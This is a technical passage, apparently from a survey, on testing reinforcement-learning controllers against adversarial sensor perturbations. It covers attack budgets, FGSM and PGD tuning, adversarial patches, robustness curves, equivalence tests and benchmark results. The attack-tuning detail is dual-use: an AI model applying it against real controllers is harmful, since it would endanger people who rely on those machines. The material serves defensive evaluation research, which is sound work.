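Researchers published results from such a search on four simulated systems in 2024. Noise below 1% of each reading's range could cause failures in the lunar lander and in an aircraft collision-avoidance system, where the minimum was 0.63%. When only the bearing to the other aircraft was changed, the minimum rose to 1.4% of the range, or about 5 degrees. Engineers can use such results to decide which sensor to protect first. In a formation-flying task, the smallest noise that caused a collision was much larger, at 7.1%.

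Other attacks can also be compared with the exact minimum that the search finds. The table shows how much noise four methods needed to make a controller drop a pole it was balancing on a cart. In these 50 trials, the exact minimum was 1.6% of each reading's range.

| Method | First success | Success in every trial |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Learned attacker | 1.65% | 2.5% |
| Planned attack on critical steps | 13.2% | 18.5% |
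| PGD at steps chosen by a rule | 14.7% | 23.9% |

A tester who raised the budget until the PGD attack first succeeded would overestimate the controller's tolerance by a factor of nine. The two weakest attacks perturbed only about eight of the 15 steps, but that does not fully explain the gap, because the exact search found some failures that needed only six perturbed steps.

The guarantee covers only a short time because the search tree grows quickly with each step. Fifteen steps of pole-balancing last 0.3 seconds. With the lander's four actions, 15 steps allow about a billion action sequences, although the search skips most of them. The search also requires replacing continuous actions with a few fixed values, which changes the controller. In the formation task, the perturbations that made the simplified controller collide brought the original controller close to a collision but never caused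 one.

### Budgets over time

Most tests limit the perturbation at each step and let the attacker act at every step, so the total perturbation grows with the length of the episode. A tester can instead limit the episode as a whole, for example by allowing at most $N$ perturbed steps or a total perturbation of at most $E$:

$$\|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } t, \qquad \#\{t : \delta_t \ne 0\} \le N, \qquad \sum_t \|\delta_t\| \le E$$

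The most harmful attack depends on which limit applies. In the simple control loop described earlier, where 90% of a deviation remains one step later, a steady error does the most harm under a limit per step. Under a limit on the total, a single burst does the most harm. Spreading the same total evenly over ten steps produces a peak deviation 65% as large, because the effects of the earlier errors have partly faded. If the limit applies to the sum of the squared perturbations, spreading is more harmful, and an even error over 12 steps produces roughly double the peak of a single burst. A controller that withstands a small steady error may therefore still fail under a short, large one.

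When an attacker can perturb only some of the steps, timing affects how much harm the attack does. In Kos and Song's Pong experiments, one attack perturbed the image whenever the controller's value estimate for the original image exceeded 1.4. Its 120 or so perturbations did more harm than 125 evenly spaced ones. Both attacks left roughly 90% of the frames untouched.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of choosing important moments. A value estimate tends to stay high for several frames in a row, so the guided perturbations probably came in runs, while the evenly spaced ones were always isolated. Errors build up over consecutive perturbed frames but fade after an isolated one. Perturbing the same number of frames in runs at random times would separate the effect of choosing important moments from the effect of perturbing consecutive frames.

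A timing rule from one task may also fail in another. Saleh and colleagues tried a rule that attacks only at critical decisions, based on how close the stand-in network is to choosing a different signal. It triggered attacks at just 4% of the steps and left the average wait unchanged at 5.2 seconds. They note that the rule's threshold would need adjusting for each intersection. The other attacks in their comparison perturbed at least 76% of the steps, so the attacks were not equal even though they shared a budget of ten vehicles per lane.

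The exact search gives some idea of how often an attacker has to act. Every failure it found across the four systems needed noise at more than one step. Most failures in the two aircraft tasks needed noise at more than 75% of the steps, while most in pole-balancing and the lunar lander needed it at fewer than half. The largest perturbation often came at the start of the path in the lunar lander, but near the end in pole-balancing. A test that perturbs only the last moments before a landing could therefore miss the point where the lander is most vulnerable.

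### Training budgets, test budgets and the range to cover

A defence that trains on perturbed readings also needs a training budget. Zhang and colleagues trained each hardened controller at the budget they planned to test. For PPO, they raised the training budget steadily from zero over the first three-quarters of training, then held it constant.

Testing only at the training budget shows little about how the controller responds to perturbations of other sizes. A training penalty covers perturbations inside the training box, but the network's actions may change abruptly just outside it. Smaller perturbations also need testing, particularly after training on FGSM alone, because FGSM moves nearly every reading by exactly ε and never produces an example from inside the box.

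Limited results suggest that controllers trained against attacks at one budget can also resist attacks at others. Zhang and colleagues also tested their PPO controllers at other budgets, and the hardened ones had the higher worst score at every budget. Kos and Song found that a Pong controller retrained on FGSM resisted both larger and smaller perturbations than those it was trained on. The path-finding controllers were trained at ε = 0.15. Under PGD with five restarts, the best one beat the undefended controller by 10 percentage points at ε = 0.20 and by 33 at ε = 0.30.

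The result at 0.30 is also the less likely of the two to be inflated. During training, the study chose which version of the network to keep based on its success under FGSM and PGD at budgets of 0.10 and 0.20. The final tests used new maps but the same two attacks, so scores at those budgets may be slightly too high.

Testing at a single budget can make the same defence look perfect or worthless, depending on the budget chosen. Suppose an undefended controller fails at ε = 0.03 and a defended one at ε = 0.06. At 0.02 both do well, so the defence seems unnecessary. At 0.045 it seems to solve the problem, and at 0.10 it seems to do nothing. The tests therefore need to start at a budget where the attack has no effect on the undefended controller and continue until the defended one also fails.

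The collapse also helps check that the attack works. If ε covers the full range of every reading, the attacker can hide all information about the machine's state. A controller that still scores well at that budget either does not need its sensors or has faced a broken attack, such as one whose gradient is zero. Failure points differ so widely that doubling ε between tests is more efficient than raising it in equal steps. Nine doublings take ε from 0.003, the smallest MetaDrive budget, to slightly above Reacher's 1.5.

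Some measures of harm start to fall once the budget is large enough to make the controller fail. For a drone flying in circles, Fan and colleagues plotted only budgets from 0.01 to 0.05, the range in which the total safety cost rose with the budget. At larger budgets the total fell because more flights ended early, up to 94% of them at ε = 0.20. The cost per step kept rising, from 0.09 at ε = 0.01 to 0.26 at ε = 0.20, so it would have been the better measure for the full range.

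The same ε axis can also show physical limits. For the joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.2 radians, the encoder's largest error of 0.003 radians corresponds to ε = 0.015. The controller can tolerate the encoder's errors if it performs well at every ε up to 0.015, and its margin is how far ε can rise beyond that before performance becomes unacceptable.

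## Comparing a defended controller with an undefended one across budgets

A robustness curve plots a controller's performance against the budget for one kind of attack. Judging a defence requires two curves, one for the defended controller and one for the undefended baseline, which is the same controller trained and run without the defence.

### How to make a robustness curve

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed these curves for classifiers, as a replacement for scores at a single budget. With a classifier, the tester searches for the smallest perturbation that changes each input's classification. If $d_i$ is the size of that perturbation for input $i$, the curve is the fraction of the $N$ inputs that survive a budget of ε:

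$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1[d_i > \varepsilon]$$

One search per input gives the whole curve, and the curve can only fall as ε grows.

A controller's harm builds up over an episode, so a tester usually runs separate episodes at each budget:

1. Fix the attack family, its norm, loss and number of steps, and a list of budgets that starts at zero.
2. At each budget, run the undefended controller through a fixed set of starting conditions, with the attack active at every step.
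3. Plot the average return with an error bar.
4. Repeat with the defended controller, using the same starting conditions and the same physical units.
5. Draw a new pair of curves for each attack family. Sensor noise needs its own axis, marked in σ.

The last step matters because a defence can work well against one family and much less well against another, as noise training did for Fan and colleagues' circling car.

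True worst-case performance cannot improve as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. If measured performance improves with the budget, either the attack is missing the worst perturbations or the averages come from too few episodes.

A comparison at a single budget is not enough because performance curves often cross. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared four defended image classifiers. Adversarial training had the lowest error rate at ε = 1/255 (38%) but the highest at 8/255 (92%). A method that trains on a bound on the worst-case loss had an error rate of 43% at the smaller budget and 73% at the larger, where it was the best. The three authors also checked 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 reported only one budget.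 More recently, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that moving away from the standard ℓ2 budget shifted 17 defences on one image benchmark by at least five places in the ranking.

### What tracking means

Let $J_D(\varepsilon)$ be the defended controller's average return at budget ε, and $J_U(\varepsilon)$ the undefended baseline's. The defended curve tracks the baseline if

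$$|J_D(\varepsilon) - J_U(\varepsilon)| \le m \quad \text{for every tested } \varepsilon$$

where $m$ is a margin that the tester states in advance. The margin should come from what a difference would mean in practice. A safe landing and a crash differ by 200 points in the lunar lander, so a margin of 20 points tolerates about one extra crash in ten episodes.

The meaning of tracking depends on how well the baseline performs at that budget. At ε = 0, tracking is desirable because it means the defence lowers performance by no more than the margin. Where the baseline has collapsed, tracking means that the defence does not help. Where the attack leaves the baseline unharmed, tracking shows only that the defence does no damage at that budget. A useful defence therefore tracks the baseline at zero and outperforms it once the attack begins to degrade the baseline.

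Venkatesh and colleagues test two kinds of tracking on their small square with gold and bombs. One defence keeps a box of positions that fit the readings so far and picks the action with the best worst-case outcome over that box. The other, PB-GT, uses this cautious rule only while collecting training data and then acts normally. The table shows average returns over ten training runs.

| Attack | Undefended | Box defence | PB-GT |
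|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 4.06 | 4.02 | 4.06 |
| Search for the false position that causes the worst action | −20.75 | 1.98 | −16.12 |

All three controllers have the same results under PGD because the attack has no effect. Under the search, the box defence clearly helps, but PB-GT is only about 1.1 standard errors from the baseline, so there is little evidence that it helps.

Starting the plot above a budget of zero can hide a large drop in the defended controller's score when there is no attack. On the 5-by-5 grid, the controller that keeps a list of possible positions beat the undefended one, −435 points to −612, when each faced attackers trained against it. But with no attack it averaged −687, while the undefended controller averaged 7. Three or four positions typically remained possible at each step, and the defended controller avoided the bomb so cautiously that about 70% of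 its undisturbed episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit. Of the 500 trained controllers, 268 scored lower in the undisturbed test than under any of the 21 attacks.

### Testing for equivalence

A significance test that finds no difference between two methods doesn't show that they perform equally well, though papers often conclude that it does. If the sample is small enough, a test will find no difference between almost any two methods. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) also rejects this inference.

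An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the two controllers differ by at least $m$ and asks whether the data rule that out. The usual method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. At a given budget, the tester estimates the gap $\hat D$ between the two average returns and its standard error, then tests separately whether the true gap could be as low as $-m$ or as high as $+m$. If the data reject both at the 5% level, the controllers are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval

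$$\hat D \pm t_{0.95}\,\mathrm{SE}$$

lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$. With a margin of 20 points, an interval from −5 to 11 shows tracking. An interval from −24 to 30 shows neither tracking nor a difference, because it contains zero but also contains gaps larger than the margin.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give a formula for how many times each method has to be trained. If the score varies between training runs with standard deviation τ and the methods are truly equal, a test with an 80% chance of success needs

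$$n \ge \frac{2\tau^2\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{m^2} \approx \frac{17\,\tau^2}{m^2}$$

runs per method. For τ = 20 points and $m$ = 20 points, that is 18 runs. Halving the margin to 10 points raises it to 69. They advise against relying on the formula for answers below five and recommend at least five runs in those cases.

Their earlier study shows how rarely small experiments can establish that two methods perform equally well. It compared two training methods for image models, with two runs each, and found scores within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, but the results still failed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01. In simulations with the same variance, two runs per method passed the test only about 3% of the time, and an 80% chance of passing would have taken 12 runs. That figure is very uncertain because the variance was estimated from so few runs, and its 95% range is 4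 to 3,542.

Tracking is a claim about a whole curve, so the test has to succeed at every budget. This requirement doesn't raise the risk of a false claim, but it lowers the chance of success. If each of five independent tests has an 80% chance of passing, all five pass only 33% of the time. In the first lander example, restoring the overall chance to 80% would take 27 runs instead of 18. Results for the same network at neighbouring budgets are usually correlated, so the drop is smaller and fewer extra runs are needed.

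Medical statisticians face the same problem when they compare how two groups of patients respond to a range of doses. Established tests require a confidence band for the difference between the groups to stay inside the margin at every dose. In *Equivalence of regression curves*, Dette, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2015) found that these tests often miss curves that are equivalent. They instead fit a smooth curve to each group and test whether the largest distance between the two is within the margin. This method has more power, but it assumes that the fitted curves have the right shape, which is risky for a controller whose return may collapse suddenly between two budgets.

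### Why curves coincide or part in RoAd-RL

RoAd-RL, the June 2026 benchmark by Mohan and colleagues, contains clear examples of each pattern. Its six controllers come from training DQN, PPO and SAC on each of two tasks, the lunar lander and a highway-driving simulation with 25 readings. Each controller is tested under four conditions: no attack, FGSM, PGD, and a third gradient attack called JSMA, which changes only the two most influential readings at each iteration. Each condition is run with no defence and with each of seven filters that process the readings before the network receives them, which makes 192 combinations. Each combination is run at budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, with 40 episodes for each of three random seeds, for a total of 115,200 episodes.

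Because the filters don't change the network, the undefended baseline is the same controller with the filter removed. The attacks use only the network's gradients, so an adaptive attack that also accounts for the filter might do more harm.

Each published score is the area under the return curve divided by the area for the undisturbed, undefended controller, so a score of 1 means no loss. The table shows four of the 18 rows and six of the seven filters. The benchmark's table leaves out the seventh filter, which limits readings to a fixed range.

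| Filter | Lander, DQN, FGSM | Lander, SAC, PGD | Highway, PPO, PGD | Highway, SAC, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.793 | 0.590 | 1.000 | 1.004 |
| Average of the last three readings | 0.805 | 0.752 | 1.000 | 0.530 |
| Median of the last five readings | 0.794 | 0.656 | 1.000 | 0.546 |
| Added Gaussian noise, σ = 0.01 | 0.728 | 0.556 | 1.000 | 1.003 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.547 | 0.346 | 1.000 | 0.979 |
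| Clipping of outliers | −0.453 | −0.846 | 1.000 | 0.302 |
| Replacement of suspicious readings | −2.018 | −0.634 | 1.000 | 0.170 |

**Inert defences.** Under FGSM, the DQN lander scores 0.794 with the median filter and 0.793 without it. The attack does hurt this controller, so the nearly equal scores mean the filter isn't helping. A median removes isolated outliers, but Mohan and colleagues conclude that the attack's errors are correlated from step to step. If the same reading is too high at three of the last five steps, the median will usually be too high as well. The filter does appear to help the SAC lander under PGD.

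The benchmark gives no error bars, so they have to be estimated roughly. If the lander's return varies by 100 points from episode to episode and its undisturbed average is 270, then with 120 episodes at each budget, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.025. The median filter's result would be compatible with a true effect of up to about 0.04 in either direction. The averaging filter's apparent gain on the same controller, from 0.793 to 0.805, would be half a standard error.

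The PPO highway controller scores 1.000 under all three attacks and with every filter shown. Even the clipping and replacement filters, which badly degrade the lander controllers, have no effect here. The controller's return evidently doesn't depend on its readings within this range, perhaps because it nearly always chooses the same action, so these tests can't show whether any of the defences work.

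*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) reports an FGSM attack, at an unstated budget, on another DQN controller for the same highway task. The attack reduced the controller's average reward from 30.6 to 5.9 and raised its collision rate from 3% to 50%. Three filters used separately raised the reward only to between 6.6 and 7.2, but each halved the collision rate to about 25%, so a plot of reward alone would show little of their benefit. Averaging the outputs of all three filters raised the reward to 18.4 and reduced the collision rate to 9%.

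Averaging the last three readings raises the SAC lander's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. PGD against the undefended SAC lander is the most damaging attack on any undefended controller in the benchmark, so a filter has a lot of lost return to recover.

The same averaging filter roughly halves the return of the SAC highway controller, which the attacks had left unharmed. The four filters that use past readings lower this controller's score to between 0.17 and 0.55, while the two that use only the current reading leave it at 0.98 or above, so the cause is probably out-of-date information. When a reading rises steadily, an average of the last three readings is one step behind and a median of the last five is two steps behind.

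With the replacement filter, the DQN lander scores −2.018 under FGSM, −2.019 under PGD and −2.027 under JSMA. Three different attacks would be unlikely to produce such similar scores if they were causing the failure, so the filter must be causing it. The filter replaces each reading it flags as suspicious with the last one it didn't flag, so if it raises false alarms for several steps in a row, the network keeps acting on the same outdated observation.

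Rounding can do similar harm. If the filter's 16 levels span −1 to 1, they are 0.133 apart, so rounding can change a reading by up to 0.067, more than the 0.05 change from the largest attack in the benchmark.

The benchmark also included runs of the filters with no attack, but its results table omits those scores, which would have directly shown how much each defence lowers performance when there is no attack.

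### What an area under the curve hides

RoAd-RL's score reduces five points on a curve to one number:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\int_0^{0.05} J(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{0.05\;J_U(0)}$$

The budgets are unevenly spaced, so they don't count equally. If straight lines join the points, each budget's weight is half the distance between its two neighbours. The first and last budgets have only one neighbour, so their weight is half the distance to it.

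| Budget | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the score | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 25% |

The two largest budgets carry 65% of the weight. Performance without an attack carries only 5%, although most machines operate that way most of the time. A defence that halves the return without an attack therefore loses only 0.025 points.

Very different curves can have the same score. A controller that keeps its full return up to 0.025 and then falls to 20% of it at 0.05 scores 0.80. A controller that loses 20% of its return at every budget, including zero, also scores 0.80. The first suits a machine that rarely encounters large errors, and the second might suit one that often does. Dette and colleagues raise the same objection in pharmacology, where two drugs can have similar areas under very different concentration curves.

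The score also depends on the largest budget tested. Adding a budget of 0.10 to RoAd-RL's list would give half the weight to the range between 0.05 and 0.10. To rate attacks on classifiers, Scionis and colleagues measure the area up to the budget at which the best combination of attacks leaves no input correctly classified, so the endpoint varies by model instead of being fixed.

Dividing by the undisturbed return also distorts scores when that return is small. The PPO lander, the benchmark's weak controller, scores 1.428 under PGD with no defence and −16.6 under FGSM with outlier clipping. If its undisturbed return in these tests was 20 points, the first score is a gain of less than 9 points and the second is an average return of −332. If it was 122.5, its best average during training, −16.6 would mean a return of about −2,000, far below anything the other lander controllers' scores imply.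 The undisturbed return was therefore probably a few tens of points at most, and dividing by a number so close to zero produces the scores above 1.

Adding a constant to every episode's return also changes a ratio of returns. A fall from 270 to 216 points gives a score of 0.80. Adding 100 points to every episode raises that score to 0.85, although the lander flies as before. The difference between two curves stays the same, which is one reason to define tracking in terms of a difference.

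### Noise, FGSM and PGD on one path-finding controller

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, published in May 2026, tests noise, FGSM and PGD on the same controllers. Four robots have to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid within 64 steps without colliding, and one robot that turns the wrong way can block the others. Each robot receives a 5-by-5 map of its surroundings, with separate layers for obstacles, other robots and a hint about the direction of its goal. All four robots use copies of the same network. The score is the percentage of robots that reach their goals.

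The study changes only how the network is trained. Its first recipe, Adv-PPO, continues from an ordinary controller trained with PPO:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the ordinary controller as the source of attacks.
2. Run episodes with correct observations and record them.
3. In each batch of training data, replace about 30% of the observations with versions perturbed by FGSM or PGD at ε = 0.15, using the frozen copy's gradients.
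4. Update the network with the usual PPO loss plus two penalties for changing its action probabilities when the observation changes slightly.
5. Every four rounds, test the network under FGSM and PGD on separate maps, and keep the version with the highest success rate.

Freezing the source of the attacks was important because, when the attacks came from the network being trained, its choices became almost deterministic within a few rounds and it stopped exploring.

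The loss in step 4, leaving out PPO's standard extra terms, is

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\mathrm{PPO}} + \kappa\,\mathbb E_o\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.15} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(o)\,\|\,\pi(o+\delta)\bigr)\Bigr] + \beta\,\mathbb E_{o,u}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(o)\,\|\,\pi(o+u)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here KL measures how far the action probabilities move. The first penalty is the state-adversarial regularisation of Zhang and colleagues, which penalises this movement under the worst perturbation that a five-step PGD search finds. The second penalises it under an average perturbation, with $u$ drawn uniformly between −0.08 and 0.08. The weight β is 0.8 throughout. The weight κ starts at zero, so that the network can learn the task first, and then rises to 0.8.

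The second recipe, Adv-PPO+MACER, takes the best Adv-PPO network and trains it for another 50,000 steps with an extra term. The term comes from randomised smoothing, a method that adds Gaussian noise to an observation many times and takes the action the network chooses most often. If the most common action has probability $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up has $p_B$, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

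$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

can change the majority choice. $R$ is the certified radius, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. After each ordinary update, the recipe proceeds as follows:

1. Make four noisy copies of each observation, with σ = 0.10.
2. Estimate $R$ from the actions the network chooses on those copies.
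3. Skip the observation if the majority choice differs from the action the network picks without noise.
4. Otherwise, if $R$ is below 0.20, take a small extra training step that increases it.

When only two actions are plausible, a radius of 0.20 requires the network to choose the same one on 97.7% of noisy copies. The easiest way for training to achieve that is to put all the probability on one action in every state, which again stops exploration. The recipe therefore gives the new term a weight of only 0.05 and increases PPO's reward for varied actions. Weights of 0.30 or more caused the collapse within a few rounds.

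### Mean and worst results over 21 attack settings

The test runs 30 episodes in each of 21 settings: FGSM and PGD at five budgets each, Gaussian noise at four levels, salt-and-pepper noise at four rates and channel dropout at three. The last recipe's figures are averages over three training runs.

| Training | No attack | Mean of 21 settings | Worst setting | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
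| PPO, undefended | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Radius term added after training (MACER) | 59.2% | 65.0% | 8.3% | 0.183 |
| Radius term added after training (Adv-PPO+MACER) | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 0.207 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adv-PPO+MACER | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 0.141 |

The undefended controller's mean of 73.3% obscures its result under FGSM at ε = 0.20, where only 3 of 120 robots reached their goals. FGSM reduced performance more than PGD here, as it did for RoAd-RL's DQN lander.

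The mean also depends on which settings the tester includes. Of the 21 settings, eleven are noise and ten are gradient attacks. If the undefended controller had kept 95% success in all eleven noise settings, its average over the gradient attacks would have been 49%. Adding more mild noise settings would raise the mean without making any controller safer. For Adv-PPO+MACER, the mean almost equals the undisturbed score, and the 20 settings other than its worst average about 96%. Its remaining weakness is concentrated in very few settings and is visible only in the worst-case column.

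Taking the worst of 21 noisy results exaggerates the damage somewhat. A controller with a true success rate of 95% in all 21 settings would typically score about 91% in its worst one by chance. The worst scores in the table are far lower than 91%.

The two controllers with the largest certified radii fail even without an attack. For the combined version, the study trained an Adv-PPO network, then trained a copy to have a large radius on situations recorded from the first network. The copy behaved slightly differently, so it reached situations missing from those recordings, where it had not learned to act usefully. Adv-PPO+MACER avoids this by computing the radius on situations the current network reaches.

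A large certified radius means only that the action is stable. A controller that always waits has an unlimited certified radius, even though no robot ever moves. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) similarly proves that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius. It also shows that the average is very sensitive to improvements on easy inputs. Comparing the defended controller with the baseline at ε = 0 reveals the problem, because the defended controller's success is 37 to 38 percentage points lower.

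The certificate covers little of what was tested. An ℓ∞ attack that moves all 75 map entries by ε has an ℓ2 length of 8.7ε, so a radius of 0.141 guarantees stability only up to ε = 0.016. The guarantee also applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to the plain network that the robots run. When the robots used the majority vote, their success rate without disturbances fell to about 65%.

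### How large a gap has to be

Every figure in the study's PGD test with five restarts corresponds to a whole number of robots out of 120, from 30 episodes with four robots each. If all 120 outcomes were independent, a success rate $p$ would have a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/120}$, and the squared standard errors of two controllers would add:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_D(1-p_D)}{120} + \frac{p_U(1-p_U)}{120}}$$

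For Adv-PPO at ε = 0.20, this gives $\sqrt{0.037^2 + 0.041^2}$, or 5.5 percentage points. The table compares both recipes with the undefended controller.

| Recipe | ε | Defended | Undefended | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-PPO | 0.20 | 79.2% | 72.5% | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Adv-PPO+MACER | 0.20 | 82.5% | 72.5% | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| Adv-PPO | 0.30 | 68.3% | 42.5% | 25.8 | 4.2 |
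| Adv-PPO+MACER | 0.30 | 75.8% | 42.5% | 33.3 | 5.6 |

At ε = 0.20, Adv-PPO's advantage is eight robots out of 120, which could easily be chance. The 90% interval for the gap runs from −2 to 16 points, so the data show neither that the controllers differ nor that they track each other to within 5 points. Even if the two were equal, an 80% chance of demonstrating tracking at this success rate would require about 310 episodes per controller instead of 30.

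The comparison is clearer without an attack (ε = 0), where Adv-PPO brought 116 robots to their goals and the undefended controller brought 115. The same calculation gives a 90% interval of −3.2 to 4.9 points for the difference in success rate, which just fits inside a 5-point margin. Assuming independence, Adv-PPO therefore performs about as well as the undefended controller here.

That assumption is wrong in two ways, and they pull in opposite directions. First, every controller faces the same maps. If a map is hard for one controller it is probably hard for the other, and comparing them map by map removes this shared variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a paired comparison, where $r$ is the correlation between the two controllers' scores:

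$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_D^2 + \mathrm{SE}_U^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_D\,\mathrm{SE}_U}$$

With $r = 0.5$, Adv-PPO's gap at ε = 0.20 would rise from 1.2 to 1.7 standard errors.

Second, the four robots in an episode affect one another. When one blocks a corridor, several may fail together, so 120 robots provide less information than 120 independent trials. If the outcomes of two robots in the same episode have a correlation of $c$, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + 3c$. The standard error is 1.6 times as large at $c = 0.5$, and twice as large if all four robots always succeed or fail together. Doubling it would shrink the gap at ε = 0.30 from 5.6 standard errors to 2.8. Miller found an even larger effect in a reading test for language models, where many questions share a passage and the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

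A tester with the raw results can account for both the shared maps and the robots' influence on each other in one calculation. For each of the 30 maps, the tester subtracts the number of robots that succeeded with the undefended controller from the number that succeeded with the defended one, then computes the standard error of the average of those 30 differences.

The study reports that Adv-PPO+MACER has an average advantage of 2.4 percentage points over Adv-PPO, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 4.9 computed by resampling the 21 attack settings. The interval reflects how much the advantage varies between settings, but doesn't account for variation between training runs.

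### Why several training runs are needed

Training the same recipe twice produces two different networks. Knopov and Shvai separate this source of variation from the noise in testing each network. For $n$ trained networks per method, the standard error of the gap satisfies

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_D^2 + v_D}{n} + \frac{\sigma_U^2 + v_U}{n}$$

where σ² is the variance between training runs and $v$ is the variance from testing each network on a limited number of episodes. Running more episodes reduces $v$ but leaves σ² unchanged. With one network per method, the tester has no way to estimate σ² at all.

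In the path-finding study, the undefended controller and Adv-PPO were each trained once. Adv-PPO+MACER was trained three times, with success rates of 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2% in the worst setting, a standard deviation of 6.0 points. Testing on 120 robots would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. Because variances add, this leaves a standard deviation of roughly 4.6 points for differences between the networks. This estimate is crude because it rests on three values. All three runs also started from the same Adv-PPO network, so runs trained separately from the start would probably differ more.

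At ε = 0.20, the gap between 79.2% and 72.5% shrinks from 1.2 standard errors to 0.8 when we include 4.6 points of training variation for each method. At ε = 0.30, the gap between 75.8% and 42.5% shrinks from 5.6 standard errors to 3.8. The advantage at 0.30 is therefore likely to be real under this attack, but the one at 0.20 remains uncertain.

Training runs can differ much more than this. Venkatesh and colleagues trained five undefended networks to balance a pole on a cart, and all five reached the maximum score of 500 without an attack. Under uniform noise of up to 0.05, they averaged 291, with a standard deviation of 181 between networks. With the box defence, all five also scored 500 without an attack, and they averaged 484 under the noise. But the benefit varied by network. One scored 500 under noise with or without the defence, so testing it alone would have shown no benefit. Another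 scored 417 with the defence and 471 without it, so testing only that network would have suggested that the defence does harm.

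## Checking that a defence's advantage is real

A defended controller can outscore an undefended one because it is more robust, or because the attack happens to work less well on it. Let $W_D$ and $W_U$ be the true worst-case returns of the defended and undefended controllers at some budget. An attack usually misses the worst case, so it leaves them with $W_D + e_D$ and $W_U + e_U$, where $e_D$ and $e_U$ are zero or more. The measured gap is

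$$(W_D + e_D) - (W_U + e_U) = (W_D - W_U) + (e_D - e_U)$$

Suppose the defended controller scores 100 points higher than the other in a test under attack. If the worst case is 80 points below the defended controller's score and 10 points below the other's, the real advantage is only 30 points. Running more episodes makes the 100-point estimate more precise but does not correct it.

Research on image classifiers showed how common this problem is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven worked mainly by making gradients useless to an attacker. Its attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gave testers a checklist based on such experience. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues,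 2020) then broke thirteen newer defences, nearly all of which had passed tests with attacks designed for the defence. These three papers are now mainly of historical interest, but the same weaknesses appear in controller tests from 2026.

### Steps that are too small

An attack with too few steps, or steps that are too small, may do much less harm than its budget allows. *Median Temporal Ensembling*, from September 2026, tuned its attacks before testing any defence. It studies simulated robot arms whose controllers predict a "chunk" of future actions from each camera observation. The chunks overlap, so the controller has several predictions for each time step and normally averages them. In one task the arm puts a can in a bin, and in another it fits a square nut onto a peg.

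One attack adds a patch, a small image fixed in the scene, that earlier researchers designed and released. The study retrained the patch with the same random seed, batch size and number of passes over the data, changing only the update rule and the step size. The table gives the undefended controller's success rate over 200 episodes per entry.

| Patch | Can | Square nut |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 17.5% | 68.0% |
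| Retrained with the published step size, 0.0001 | 18.5% | 70.0% |
| Retrained with a step size of 0.005 | 2.5% | 47.5% |

In the can task, a step size of 0.0005 already reduced success to 3.0%, so the published step size was about a fifth of what the attack needed.

The other attack used PGD on short bursts of camera observations, with ε = 0.03. When it altered two of every seven observations in the can task, success fell from 100% to 78% with 50 steps, 56% with 200 and 64% with 500. The study chose 200 steps. The higher success rate at 500 steps may be due to chance, because repeating one 50-episode test with the same seeds changed the success rate by 8 percentage points.

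The tuning changed the verdict on one defence, which retrains the part of the network that processes images so that it responds less to the patch. The study measured the share of the lost success that the defence recovered:

$$\frac{\text{success with defence} - \text{success without defence}}{\text{success without attack} - \text{success without defence}}$$

In the can task, this share fell from 44% with the released patch to 7.3% with the strongest one, and for the square nut it fell from 60% to 26%. The retraining had reduced the gradients to between 11% and 21% of their original size but largely kept their direction. Smaller gradients do little to stop an attack that uses only the gradient's sign, because its step size doesn't depend on the gradient's size.

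The study's own defence replaces the average of the overlapping predictions with their median. It recovered 82%, 75% and 78% of the loss when the burst attack searched for 50, 200 and 500 steps, so its benefit did not depend on a short search. That attack was not designed to beat the median, so the study added a test that set the corrupted predictions directly to the values that would move the median furthest within the range of the clean ones. With a nominal three of every seven observations corrupted, the controller still fitted the square nut in 83.5% of episodes. Success fell to 65.0% when the test pushed the median in the same direction over successive steps.

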